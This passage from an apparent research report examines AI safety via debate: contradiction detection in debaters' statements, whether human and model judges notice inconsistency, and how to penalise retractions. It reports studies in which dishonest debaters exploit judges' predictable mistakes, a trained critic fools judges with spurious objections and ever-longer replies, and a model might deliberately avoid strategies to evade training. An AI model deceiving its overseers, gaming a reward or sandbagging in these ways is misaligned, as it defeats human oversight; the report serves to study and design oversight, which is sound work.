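If software wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, it will produce about eight false alarms. If the debater has contradicted itself once and the software detects it, one of about nine warnings will be correct.

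An honest opponent with a store of the same size would also get about eight warnings. Counting warnings would therefore be a poor way to tell which debater is dishonest, because chance typically moves each total by about three either way. To average at most one false alarm per ten stores of this size, the software could wrongly flag no more than one pair in 7,800.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. A good model's average error rate could be much lower, because many pairs concern unrelated subjects, which it should rarely confuse. But debaters keep returning to the same few points, which produces many pairs that look alike.

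A second check can remove some false alarms. Ma and colleagues' auditor had to confirm each conflict before ending a story. If the second check were independent and also wrong 1% of the time, it would reduce eight false alarms to about 0.08 on average. But a model that misreads two statements once may well misread them again. If it repeated half its mistakes, four false alarms would remain.

Checking each new turn against the whole debate requires far fewer decisions. GPT-5 had an 8% false-alarm rate when it read full dialogues in Lewis and colleagues' test. At that rate, ten turns would produce an average of about 0.8 false alarms instead of eight, with a 57% chance of at least one if the errors were independent. The rate could be higher in a real debate, where the arguments are denser than in everyday conversation.

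### Contradictions that need three statements

A detector that compares statements two at a time would miss the contradiction in the bridge debate, even if it judged every pair correctly. After turn 7, A's store contains five statements: the bridge can reopen (R), it passed every load test (P), the load tests left out heavy lorries (G), heavy lorries use the bridge (L), and the tests covered every vehicle that uses it (C). Any two of these can be true together, but G, L and C can't all be true.

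Software could find a contradiction among three statements by checking every group of three, but 40 statements form 9,880 such groups. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 99 false alarms, and it would still miss contradictions that only appear when four statements are combined.

It is more practical to ask a model whether all the statements in the store can be true together. If the answer is no, the model also has to show which ones conflict, or the judge can't check the result. Software can find them by leaving out one statement at a time:

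| Statement left out | Can the remaining statements all be true? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| R | No | Discards R |
| P | No | Discards P |
| G | Yes | Puts G back |
| L | Yes | Puts L back |
| C | Yes | Puts C back |

This leaves G, L and C, and removing any one of them would end the conflict. The method works for contradictions among any number of statements, and it takes at most 40 further questions for a store of 40 statements.

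But each answer depends on the model's judgement, and one mistake can remove a statement that matters. The model also has to supply the unstated link between G, L and C. The detection scores above don't separate contradictions between two statements from those that need three, so they don't show how reliably models can do this.

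## Do judges notice when a debater is inconsistent?

Most experiments have studied only whether debate makes judges more accurate, which is a separate question from whether judges notice contradictions. A judge of the bridge debate could miss the conflict at turn 7 and still reach a sensible verdict, because untested heavy lorries are a good reason for caution. Another judge could spot the conflict, decide that A is a liar and get the answer wrong, because A may still be right about the bridge.

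A direct test of whether judges notice inconsistency would use two versions of the same debate, one with a planted contradiction and one without, and ask judges afterwards what they had noticed. No such experiment on oversight debates appears to have been published. The direct evidence is about judges' accuracy, so conclusions about what they notice have to be drawn from their mistakes, their later reports and research on witnesses, and most of these conclusions are inferences.

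### Accuracy in the early experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the short, verified quotations they provided. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with language models as debaters.

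| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Correct with no help | Correct with consultancy | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A third experiment, by Kenton and others in 2024, also found judges more accurate with debate than with consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question alone. Much of the gain in the table may therefore come from the quotations, which gave judges facts they couldn't get any other way. Those facts would help even a judge who never compared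 a debater's statements with each other.

Judges with strong opinions are a harder test of debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and judges who already held views on the subject. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%.

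### An experiment in which debaters could not concede

The largest recent study of human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026. It covers ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. On each question, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. One defended a true statement and the other a false one. For example, one said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it only paid for research and then lost interest.

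Each person chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers picked the sample so that about half began with a false belief about the wider subject, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment, but the main result comes from 92 people.

| What people read | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before and after |
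|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate on the question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| A debate on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| A consultancy on the question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

Only the first change in accuracy was statistically significant. Of those 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

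The gain is evidence that debate can correct a false belief. It's weaker evidence that these judges were reliable, because they got 53 of 92 answers right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Most of the improvement came from people who started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half of them were still wrong after the debate.

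The results for model judges went in both directions. The table shows models that received no instruction about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

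Of these changes, only those for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are unlikely to be due to chance. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. When the researchers told models to adopt a general belief that was false in half of the cases, accuracy before the debate fell to around 50%. Debate then raised it to about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4o, but had little effect on the other three large models.

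None of this shows whether judges notice inconsistency, because the instructions largely prevented it. Each debater received the instruction "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement" and had to base all of its arguments on one general belief. For instance, the debater who denied the ban on supersonic flights had to argue throughout as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A debater under these rules could still contradict itself on a detail, but it couldn't concede a point and later deny it, as A does in the bridge debate.

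In the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues gave the GPT-4 debaters more freedom, letting them concede smaller points and revise their arguments as long as they never gave up their answer. Contradictions like A's were therefore possible in those debates, but the researchers didn't count them.

### Mistakes that a debater can exploit

Judges who keep making the same mistake cause more trouble than judges who make random ones, because a debater can learn to exploit a predictable mistake. Voudouris and others call this judge hacking in a theoretical paper from 2026. They show how a dishonest debater could win this way and suggest that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. If all judges tend to overlook contradictions that only appear when three statements are taken together, a dishonest debater can safely contradict itself in that way, and adding judges of the same kind won't help.

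The October 2026 study tested juries. When seven different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Seven copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion than before. Human judges did best when they were grouped in threes and their votes were weighted by confidence, with accuracy rising from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

When people discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. These debaters had little opportunity to contradict themselves, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in debates where they do. Discussion should be especially useful for contradictions, because a judge who has spotted one can point it out to the others. If each of three judges independently had a 40% chance of noticing a contradiction, at least one would notice it 78% of the time.

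The opponent's ability matters too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate to score proposed answers for training, and debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Something similar probably holds for contradictions. An opponent who is no better than the judge at connecting G, L and C will not point out the conflict at turn 7.

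Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to a direct test of what judges notice. They generated debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later turns to include one of four rhetorical tricks:

- anchoring, which makes the judge lean on the first information given;
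- extra length;
- jargon that adds nothing;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Of the four tricks, fallacies are the most similar to contradictions. The estimated effect of fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but this is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

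Two features of the design affect how far this result applies. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the trick and none away from it, so an average attempt at the same tricks might work less well. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never objected to the trick. The experiment measured how people cope with bad arguments when nobody points out their flaws, but the case for debate depends on an opponent pointing them out.

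Speaking order mattered more than the tricks did. People found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

### What judges overlooked

Liu and colleagues asked judges about bias after they had given their verdicts. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a trick, and 11% identified which trick it was. Judges who identified that side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the trick may have made them less likely to vote for that side, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

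Of the 369 people, 242 explained their verdict in writing. Those who focused on physical evidence, rather than on things like a suspect's motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. What a judge pays attention to may therefore matter a lot, though Liu and colleagues note that this association doesn't prove that pointing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate.

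These results concern rhetorical tricks and types of evidence, not contradictions. Nobody had planted contradictions in the debates, and the debaters had instructions to stick to the facts of the story. The same method could test how judges respond to contradictions, by rewriting one side's last turn so that it conflicts with something that side said earlier.

The best study of judges' mistakes is still the 2023 one by Michael and colleagues. They went through every debate between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per debate. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 24 debates.

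| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the other debater | 21% |
| The honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% |

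The study has no category for missed contradictions. Some may be among the 38%, since "you said the opposite earlier" is one kind of clear argument. Even if none are, the figure is relevant because a judge who overlooks a clear argument could also overlook a clear accusation of inconsistency. However, the study labelled only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often judges in general miss what a debater says.

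Ending a debate early can also prevent a judge from seeing a contradiction between a debater's turns, and a judge who stops after one round can't see any. The debates between people lasted only 2.7 rounds on average, partly because judges lost points for every extra round. In the bridge debate, A's contradiction doesn't appear until its fourth turn.

In one published transcript, the judge lost track of what a debater had said. The debate was about why a Russian spy in one of the stories sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A, who had the right answer, quoted a passage about the discovery of "a cache of small arms and ammunition". The judge then moved to 70% for the other side, partly because A "didn't mention arms at all". A objected, and the judge, who seems to have returned to the debate about a week later, admitted the mistake and ended up 99% sure of the right answer.

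A's quotation would also have been in a panel beside the transcript, where the software listed every quotation in story order. This panel is similar to a commitment store, although it records evidence instead of claims. The judge still made the mistake, and A's complaint corrected it. Michael and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such lapses are. But it fits how students used the DE debating program, since most of them ignored the commitment stores on the screen.

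When judges did catch an obvious lie, they usually decided firmly against the debater who told it, although nobody had instructed them to. This was usually sensible, but in the last row of the table, an honest debater lost after making a false statement. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied deliberately because lying seemed likely to help. A judge who treated every exposed contradiction as proof of dishonesty would make the same error.

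Judges also learned to provoke inconsistency. After reviewing finished consultancies, participants advised judges to ask for more of a quoted passage and then ask the adviser to explain it, which might force a dishonest adviser to contradict itself. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong, whereas an honest adviser could never fully remove the suspicion that it was lying. Human advisers were much better at deceiving judges, winning 40% of the consultancies in which they argued for the wrong answer. An AI debater more skilled than GPT-4 was in 2023 might also be better at deceiving them.

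### Can model judges follow the structure of a debate?

To recognise that C conflicts with G and L, a judge has to keep track of which statements bear on which others. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this, using debates in which people had marked which arguments attack or support which others. Four models read the arguments in order, without these marks, and ranked them by strength. The researchers compared these rankings with ones calculated from the marks.

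The calculation uses a formal theory called Quantitative Argumentation Debate, or QuAD. Every argument starts with the same weight, w = 0.5, and its final score depends on the scores of the arguments aimed at it:

- If arguments with scores a₁, a₂, … attack it, its score is w(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…
- If arguments with scores s₁, s₂, … support it, its score is 1 − (1 − w)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…
- If it has both attackers and supporters, its score is the average of these two results.

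In the bridge debate, suppose that C, the claim that the tests covered every vehicle, is the only argument for reopening the bridge (R). C scores 0.5, which raises R from 0.5 to 0.75. B then attacks C by arguing that the tests left out lorries that use the bridge. If that argument also scores 0.5, C falls to 0.25 and R to 0.625, whereas a weaker argument would lower both scores by less.

When the models were simply asked to rank the arguments, the average correlation between their rankings and the calculated ones was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best method gave the models three worked examples and had them set out the links between arguments before ranking. This raised the correlation to 0.46 on short debates from an online encyclopedia of arguments. On the first two acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, which have 39 and 33 arguments, it was only 0.33 and 0.28.

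These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, so their scores are out of date. The drop on longer debates is more interesting, because that's where a judge most needs help with contradictions. Newer models may have overcome it, but we can't tell from this experiment.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model notices inconsistency, because QuAD's scores don't depend on who said what. In the example above, C and R would get the same scores if A had never conceded G and L. A judge might want to know both how well an argument has survived, which QuAD measures, and whether the speaker was entitled to make it, which a commitment store shows.

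Other designs give a model judge a better chance to compare statements. Debatrix, an earlier system for judging debates automatically, analyses the speeches in order, so it can consider each one in light of those before it. Prasad and Nguyen told their model judges to identify contradictions within each side's case. In the consultancies of the October 2026 study, model judges were told to ask questions that would "make inconsistencies obvious". These instructions don't show that the judges found any contradictions. Tests of automatic detectors provide stronger evidence that models can find them. GPT-5 found most of the contradictions in ordinary conversations in those tests, but a judge has to look for contradictions while also working out who is right.

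People may find it harder to notice inconsistency when a debater is fluent. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and 20 experienced human debaters. Raters scored the model higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but similarly on evidence and originality. The model won 51.2% of the time. The study didn't test whether a confident style hides contradictions, but if it does, the readers who ranked PERSUASIO's debaters from short excerpts would have been especially easy to mislead.

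### Does inconsistency predict falsehood?

Courts have long faced a version of this problem. Lawyers point out differences between a witness's statements, and jurors decide what to make of them. As *The importance of the smallest effect size of interest* explains, researchers call a statement accurate if it matches what happened and inconsistent if a detail changes from one telling to the next. Courts often can't check accuracy because they don't know what happened, but they can check consistency. Consistency appeals to the judge of an AI debate for the same reason.

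People respond to inconsistency once they are aware of it. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) review experiments with invented trials and report that even minor inconsistencies made witnesses less believable, although one study found no such effect. These experiments don't show how many inconsistencies people would miss in a long transcript.

Jurors may also give inconsistencies too much weight. According to research that Helm and Chen cite, an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about the accuracy of a witness's testimony beyond the statement that changed. A witness who gives two different colours for a car is wrong about the colour at least once, but may be right about the driver. Similarly, A's contradiction at turn 7 shows that at least one of G, L and C is false, but gives much less reason to doubt that the bridge passed every load test.

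*That's not what you said the first time* reaches a somewhat different conclusion. In its experiments, people who tried several times to recall the same items were often inconsistent, and the items they recalled inconsistently were less likely to be correct. People with more inconsistencies were also less accurate overall, which gives some support to lawyers who use inconsistency to attack a witness's general credibility. The study calls for further tests, including tests of eyewitness memory. Both findings could be true if one inconsistency reveals little about the rest of a person's account but many reveal more.

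Openly changing a story can also make a speaker less credible. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* asked mock jurors about cases in which a child had reported abuse and later withdrew the report. Although the jurors thought that children retract in about 30% of cases, they most often rated the child as only "somewhat" believable. They still convicted the defendant 62% of the time, so many of them seem to have believed the original report over the retraction. Judges in an AI debate might likewise go on believing a claim that a debater has withdrawn.

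All of this is indirect evidence about AI debaters. The recall experiments dealt with memory, so they can't show whether liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do. A debater usually has the whole transcript in its input, so forgetting is a less likely cause of inconsistency than it is for a witness. A debater may also have to defend an answer it has good reason to think is false, which few honest witnesses do. These differences could make inconsistency a better sign of falsehood in AI debate than in court. But honest models sometimes give varying answers by chance, and an opponent can search for them.

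Telling judges how to use inconsistency may not be enough. In their own experiment, Helm and Chen asked members of the public to assess witnesses who had watched a video of a laptop theft and then tried to pick out the thief. Some participants first read a warning that confident witnesses can be wrong, and others read figures for how often witnesses are right at each level of confidence. Neither the warning nor the figures seemed to help. Participants who relied on what the witness had said did better than those who drew inferences from cues such as the level of detail. If this carries over to AI debate, judges may benefit more from seeing two conflicting statements side by side than from general advice to watch for contradictions.

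### How much would better noticing help?

A simple calculation shows how noticing and accuracy are related. Suppose that one debater is honest and the other is not, and that the judge would otherwise have to guess. The judge decides against a debater if it notices a contradiction by that debater and none by the other. Let d be the share of debates in which the dishonest debater contradicts itself, h the share in which the honest one does, and m the chance that the judge notices a contradiction by either. Then

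accuracy = ½ + m(d − h)/2.

If the dishonest debater contradicts itself in 30% of debates and the honest one in 15%, a judge who notices half of the contradictions will be right 53.75% of the time, and a judge who notices all of them will be right 57.5% of the time. If both debaters contradict themselves equally often, noticing the contradictions doesn't help.

Nobody has measured d, h or m for AI debate. The calculation also leaves out everything else a judge can learn from a contradiction, such as which claim to doubt. In the bridge debate, knowing this would be more useful than a general suspicion of A, because the judge could disregard C and ask what other reason there is to reopen the bridge.

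A commitment store could increase m by keeping old concessions in view. It wouldn't widen the gap between d and h, and training could narrow that gap, because a dishonest debater that loses whenever the judge sees it contradict itself has a strong incentive to tell a consistent false story.

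## Should a debater be penalised for going back on a concession?

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish a debater whose misleading statement the opponent exposes, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. They say a debater who switches arguments should also lose, as in the holiday example. They admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but their rules are meant for debaters already trained to use the best arguments available.

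In their debate experiments, Michael and colleagues told judges simply to work out which answer was right. They chose not to have judges punish exposed lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether someone has lied. Dishonest debaters sometimes even convinced the judge that their honest opponent was lying. Michael and colleagues do expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

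A contradiction is weaker evidence of dishonesty than an exposed lie, and an openly withdrawn concession is weaker evidence still. The penalty should therefore be largest for the lie and smallest for the withdrawn concession.

### Three responses to turn 7

Suppose that B or a piece of software flags A's claim in the bridge debate that the load tests covered every vehicle (C), because it conflicts with A's two concessions about heavy lorries (G and L). The rules could respond in three ways:

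| Response | What happens next | What the judge learns | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic loss | A loses at once | Nothing more about the bridge | A loses for no good reason |
| Resolution demand | A must withdraw G, L or C, or explain why they are compatible | Which statement A gives up, and why | A explains, which uses up a turn |
| Notice | The judge sees G, L and C side by side, and the debate continues | That the three may conflict | The judge has to spot the mistake |

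If A loses automatically, B wins and the verdict is that the bridge should stay closed, even though A's contradiction doesn't settle whether the bridge is safe. The automatic loss might be useful as a training signal, but it is a poor way to answer the question.

A resolution demand produces more information. If A withdraws C, its only remaining reason for reopening the bridge is that the bridge passed every load test. If A withdraws G because of a later test with 44-tonne lorries, B can ask for the records. A also needs to be able to reply that there is no conflict, because otherwise a mistaken flag could force an honest debater to withdraw something true.

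A notice doesn't take up any of the debaters' turns, but it relies on the judge to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some judges won't. In two of its five pairings of debaters and judges, adding a critic didn't help. Those judges checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. A notice should therefore contain the quoted statements and a question to the judge about whether they conflict, not a claim that they do.

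In the same study, removing the debaters' rebuttals made no measurable difference to judges' performance. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the extra turns for a resolution demand are worthwhile, because the tasks were programming and logic puzzles where the judge could see the whole problem, and because an ordinary rebuttal is easier to evade than a demand to choose between particular statements.

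### When a flag is wrong one time in five

Suppose that a detector flags dishonest debaters in 40% of debates and honest ones in 10%. If a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest beforehand, the chance that a flagged debater is dishonest is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

Automatic loss would therefore punish an honest debater in one flagged case in five.

When exactly one of the two debaters is honest, the judge can also take into account whether the detector flagged the other one. If the flags are independent, the debates divide up as follows:

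| Debaters flagged | Share of debates |
|---|---|
| Only the dishonest one | 36% |
| Only the honest one | 6% |
| Both | 4% |
| Neither | 54% |

When the detector flags only one debater, ruling against that debater is right in 36 of 42 cases, or about 86%. This would help a lot if the judge were otherwise guessing, but the human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates between people were already right 84% of the time. If they did equally well in flagged debates, automatic loss would raise their overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. A judge who was right 90% of the time would do worse with the rule.

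The judge would do better to weigh the flag against the other evidence. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that A is the honest debater, and the detector then flags only A. This result is six times as likely if A is dishonest as it is if A is honest, so the odds in A's favour fall from 9:1 to 9:6. The judge should still be 60% sure that A is honest.

These rates are invented, and training would change them. If dishonest debaters learned to avoid contradictions so well that the detector flagged them in only 15% of debates, two in five flagged debaters would be honest.

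### What debaters would learn from a penalty

A debater can most easily avoid going back on a concession by never making one. Under automatic loss, A would do better to ignore G and L at turn 5, because C would then conflict with nothing in its store. The judge would then not learn that both sides accept two important facts. A could also replace C with a vaguer claim, such as that the tests covered "the relevant vehicles". Irving and colleagues propose asking debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. That would let an honest debater express doubt without being vague.

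An automatic loss also does little to deter a debater that already expects to lose. Irving and colleagues note that when only winning counts, a player who is behind benefits from taking risks, which may include lying. They suggest letting the judge award a score between −1 and 1, so that a failed risk can make a defeat worse.

Debate training can discourage concessions even without a special penalty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model proposes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic responds. The proposer's reward is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Under one version of its instructions, the critic should confirm correct solutions, but it will usually receive very little reward when it does. A critic is unlikely to keep following instructions to concede fairly after much training if conceding lowers its reward.

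*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares two goals for debaters. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in another model's answers. Some pairs competed to convince a judge, while others were told to agree with each other's correct points and supply missing evidence. Scores are out of 100 and reward finding mistakes more than avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62 when they competed and 84 when they collaborated, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 alone.

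This doesn't show that concessions caused the improvement, because the collaborating models also had to check their quotations and look for flaws in their own claims. Chen and colleagues also didn't train the models to collaborate. In their theory, a debater earns a reward for giving the judge information about the right answer, which is hard to measure when nobody knows it. Models can also agree too readily. When they had to reach a consensus, a stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one.

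### Should open retraction be free?

A penalty can also stop an honest debater from correcting itself. Let q be the chance that the opponent exposes a mistake, x the cost of being exposed, and y the cost of withdrawing the mistake openly. Leaving any benefit from the mistake aside, it pays to withdraw it only if

y < qx.

If the rules treat every reversal as a defeat, y equals x, and a debater does better to keep quiet about a mistake unless exposure is certain. If open retraction carries no penalty, y is zero, and correcting the mistake is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of exposure. Allowing debaters to retract openly without penalty would therefore remove much of the harm that penalising contradictions does to honest debaters.

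The objection is that free retraction lets a debater try out false claims. If B misses one, A benefits. If B objects, A withdraws it and tries another, while B has used up a turn. Let g be the benefit of a false claim that nobody challenges. Trying one is worthwhile if

(1 − q)g > qy,

which is always true when y is zero and B might miss the claim.

Suppose a debater loses 100 points for an exposed error and gains 20 for a false claim that goes unchallenged. If opponents catch half of all errors, the penalty for a retraction must be more than 20 points to deter false claims and less than 50 to encourage honest corrections. If they catch only a quarter, it must be more than 60 and less than 25, which is impossible. A single penalty for all retractions is therefore harder to set when opponents catch fewer errors.

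Debaters could instead be allowed to retract a claim without penalty until someone objects, and be given a small penalty for retracting it afterwards. An honest debater that noticed its own mistake could then correct it without being penalised. A debater trying out a false claim would have no reason to withdraw it before an objection, so it would usually incur the penalty. In the bridge debate, A would not be penalised for withdrawing G because of new tests before claiming C, but would be penalised for dropping C after B had exposed the conflict. The penalty would have to be small enough that a debater persuaded by a good objection would still rather admit its mistake than go on defending it.

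Withdrawn claims should also stay visible to the judge. One withdrawal means little, but a debater that has made and dropped six claims in a row is probably testing what it can get away with. A debater that withdraws a concession should have to give a reason, because its opponent may have built an argument on that concession.

Irving and colleagues describe a more radical option, in which a new pair of agents makes each pair of statements and the judge scores each pair separately. The agent making Alice's seventh statement would then have no reason to defend a lie or an honest mistake by the agent that made her second. But the judge would have to evaluate individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

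### Training models to be consistent

Reinforcement learning can make a model more consistent, though the clearest demonstration didn't involve debate. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a chat partner, a student and a patient. They measured consistency in three ways, each with a larger model as judge:

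- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the model's lines that fit the description of its role.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit everything the model said earlier.
- Q&A consistency is how often the model's answers to questions about its role match the description.

Only the first of these served as the reward. The table gives the average prompt-to-line score, where 1 means every line fits the role. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate example dialogues.

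| Role | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The gains are large, but the same reward could be bad for debaters. A debater's role is to defend its assigned answer, so the reward would teach it never to give up that answer. The debater could still concede G and L and then claim C, because all three fit the role of someone who wants the bridge to reopen.

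The line-to-line measure is closer to a commitment store. For a conversation with T lines r₁, r₂, …, it is

(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ),

where t runs from 2 to T, i runs over the lines before t, and J is 1 if two lines are consistent and 0 if they aren't. A conceded G and L in the same turn, so the formula could catch the conflict with C. If A had conceded them in separate turns, each pair of lines would be compatible and A would get full marks.

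The formula also never removes a line, so a debater that openly withdrew G and then claimed C would lose marks for changing its mind. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may penalise justified changes.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that line-to-line consistency is unreliable on its own. As conversations with two of the models got longer, prompt-to-line scores fell while line-to-line scores rose. They suspect that out-of-character lines tended to agree with each other. A dishonest debater with a coherent false story would score well for the same reason.

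### Has debate training made debaters more consistent?

Nobody seems to have measured this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the debater's answer. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Arnesen and colleagues also tracked how often debaters won and whether they could convince a different judge, but none of these measures counts contradictions.

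Each debater gave only two speeches, so they had little opportunity to go back on a concession. Judges did just as well after one speech from each debater, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected their decisions. Exposing contradictions probably contributed little to the improvement.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a more recent Google DeepMind experiment with stronger models. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The researchers measured accuracy, reward and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, but not consistency. The judge decided whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a solution that contradicted itself could still earn full reward.

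That paper also describes a 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The paper mentions no measure of consistency in that experiment either. Google DeepMind's own critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer responses until the researchers introduced word limits. A critic rewarded for each contradiction it reported would probably learn to report false ones, so false accusations should be penalised too.

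Developers could also model a milder penalty on the word limits. A debater that exceeded its limit lost reward in proportion to the excess but could still win. Developers could likewise deduct a little reward for an unresolved contradiction and let the judge decide on the answer.

### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI research agent trained through debate. It depends on four claims:

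1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers almost all of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty here as giving correct answers, so fewer contradictions would support the second claim only if debaters also gave fewer wrong answers. To test this, developers would have to train debaters with and without the penalty and compare how often they gave wrong answers, conceded true points and corrected their own mistakes.

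The first claim requires evidence that the debaters haven't overlooked or avoided better strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry especially that a model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. As one check, they propose freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing well already. Developers could test consistency the same way, by training B to find contradictions in what a frozen A says. If B soon finds many, A looked consistent only because its earlier opponents were weak.

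A debater might pass this test and still switch between meanings of a term, as in the iceberg debate. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate, which their safety case uses, lacks cross-examination's protection against this. A penalty for contradiction would help only if the detector compared the term's meaning across all the parts.

The detector's mistakes also matter. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out during training, and worry more about systematic ones. By the same reasoning, occasional random flags against honest debaters might do little harm, but a detector that regularly mistook corrections for contradictions would train debaters not to correct themselves. However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that unreliable feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately when models learn through debate, so random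 errors may be more harmful than this reasoning suggests. If the same is true of contradiction flags, developers should use an unreliable detector only to notify the judge, and keep its flags out of the reward.
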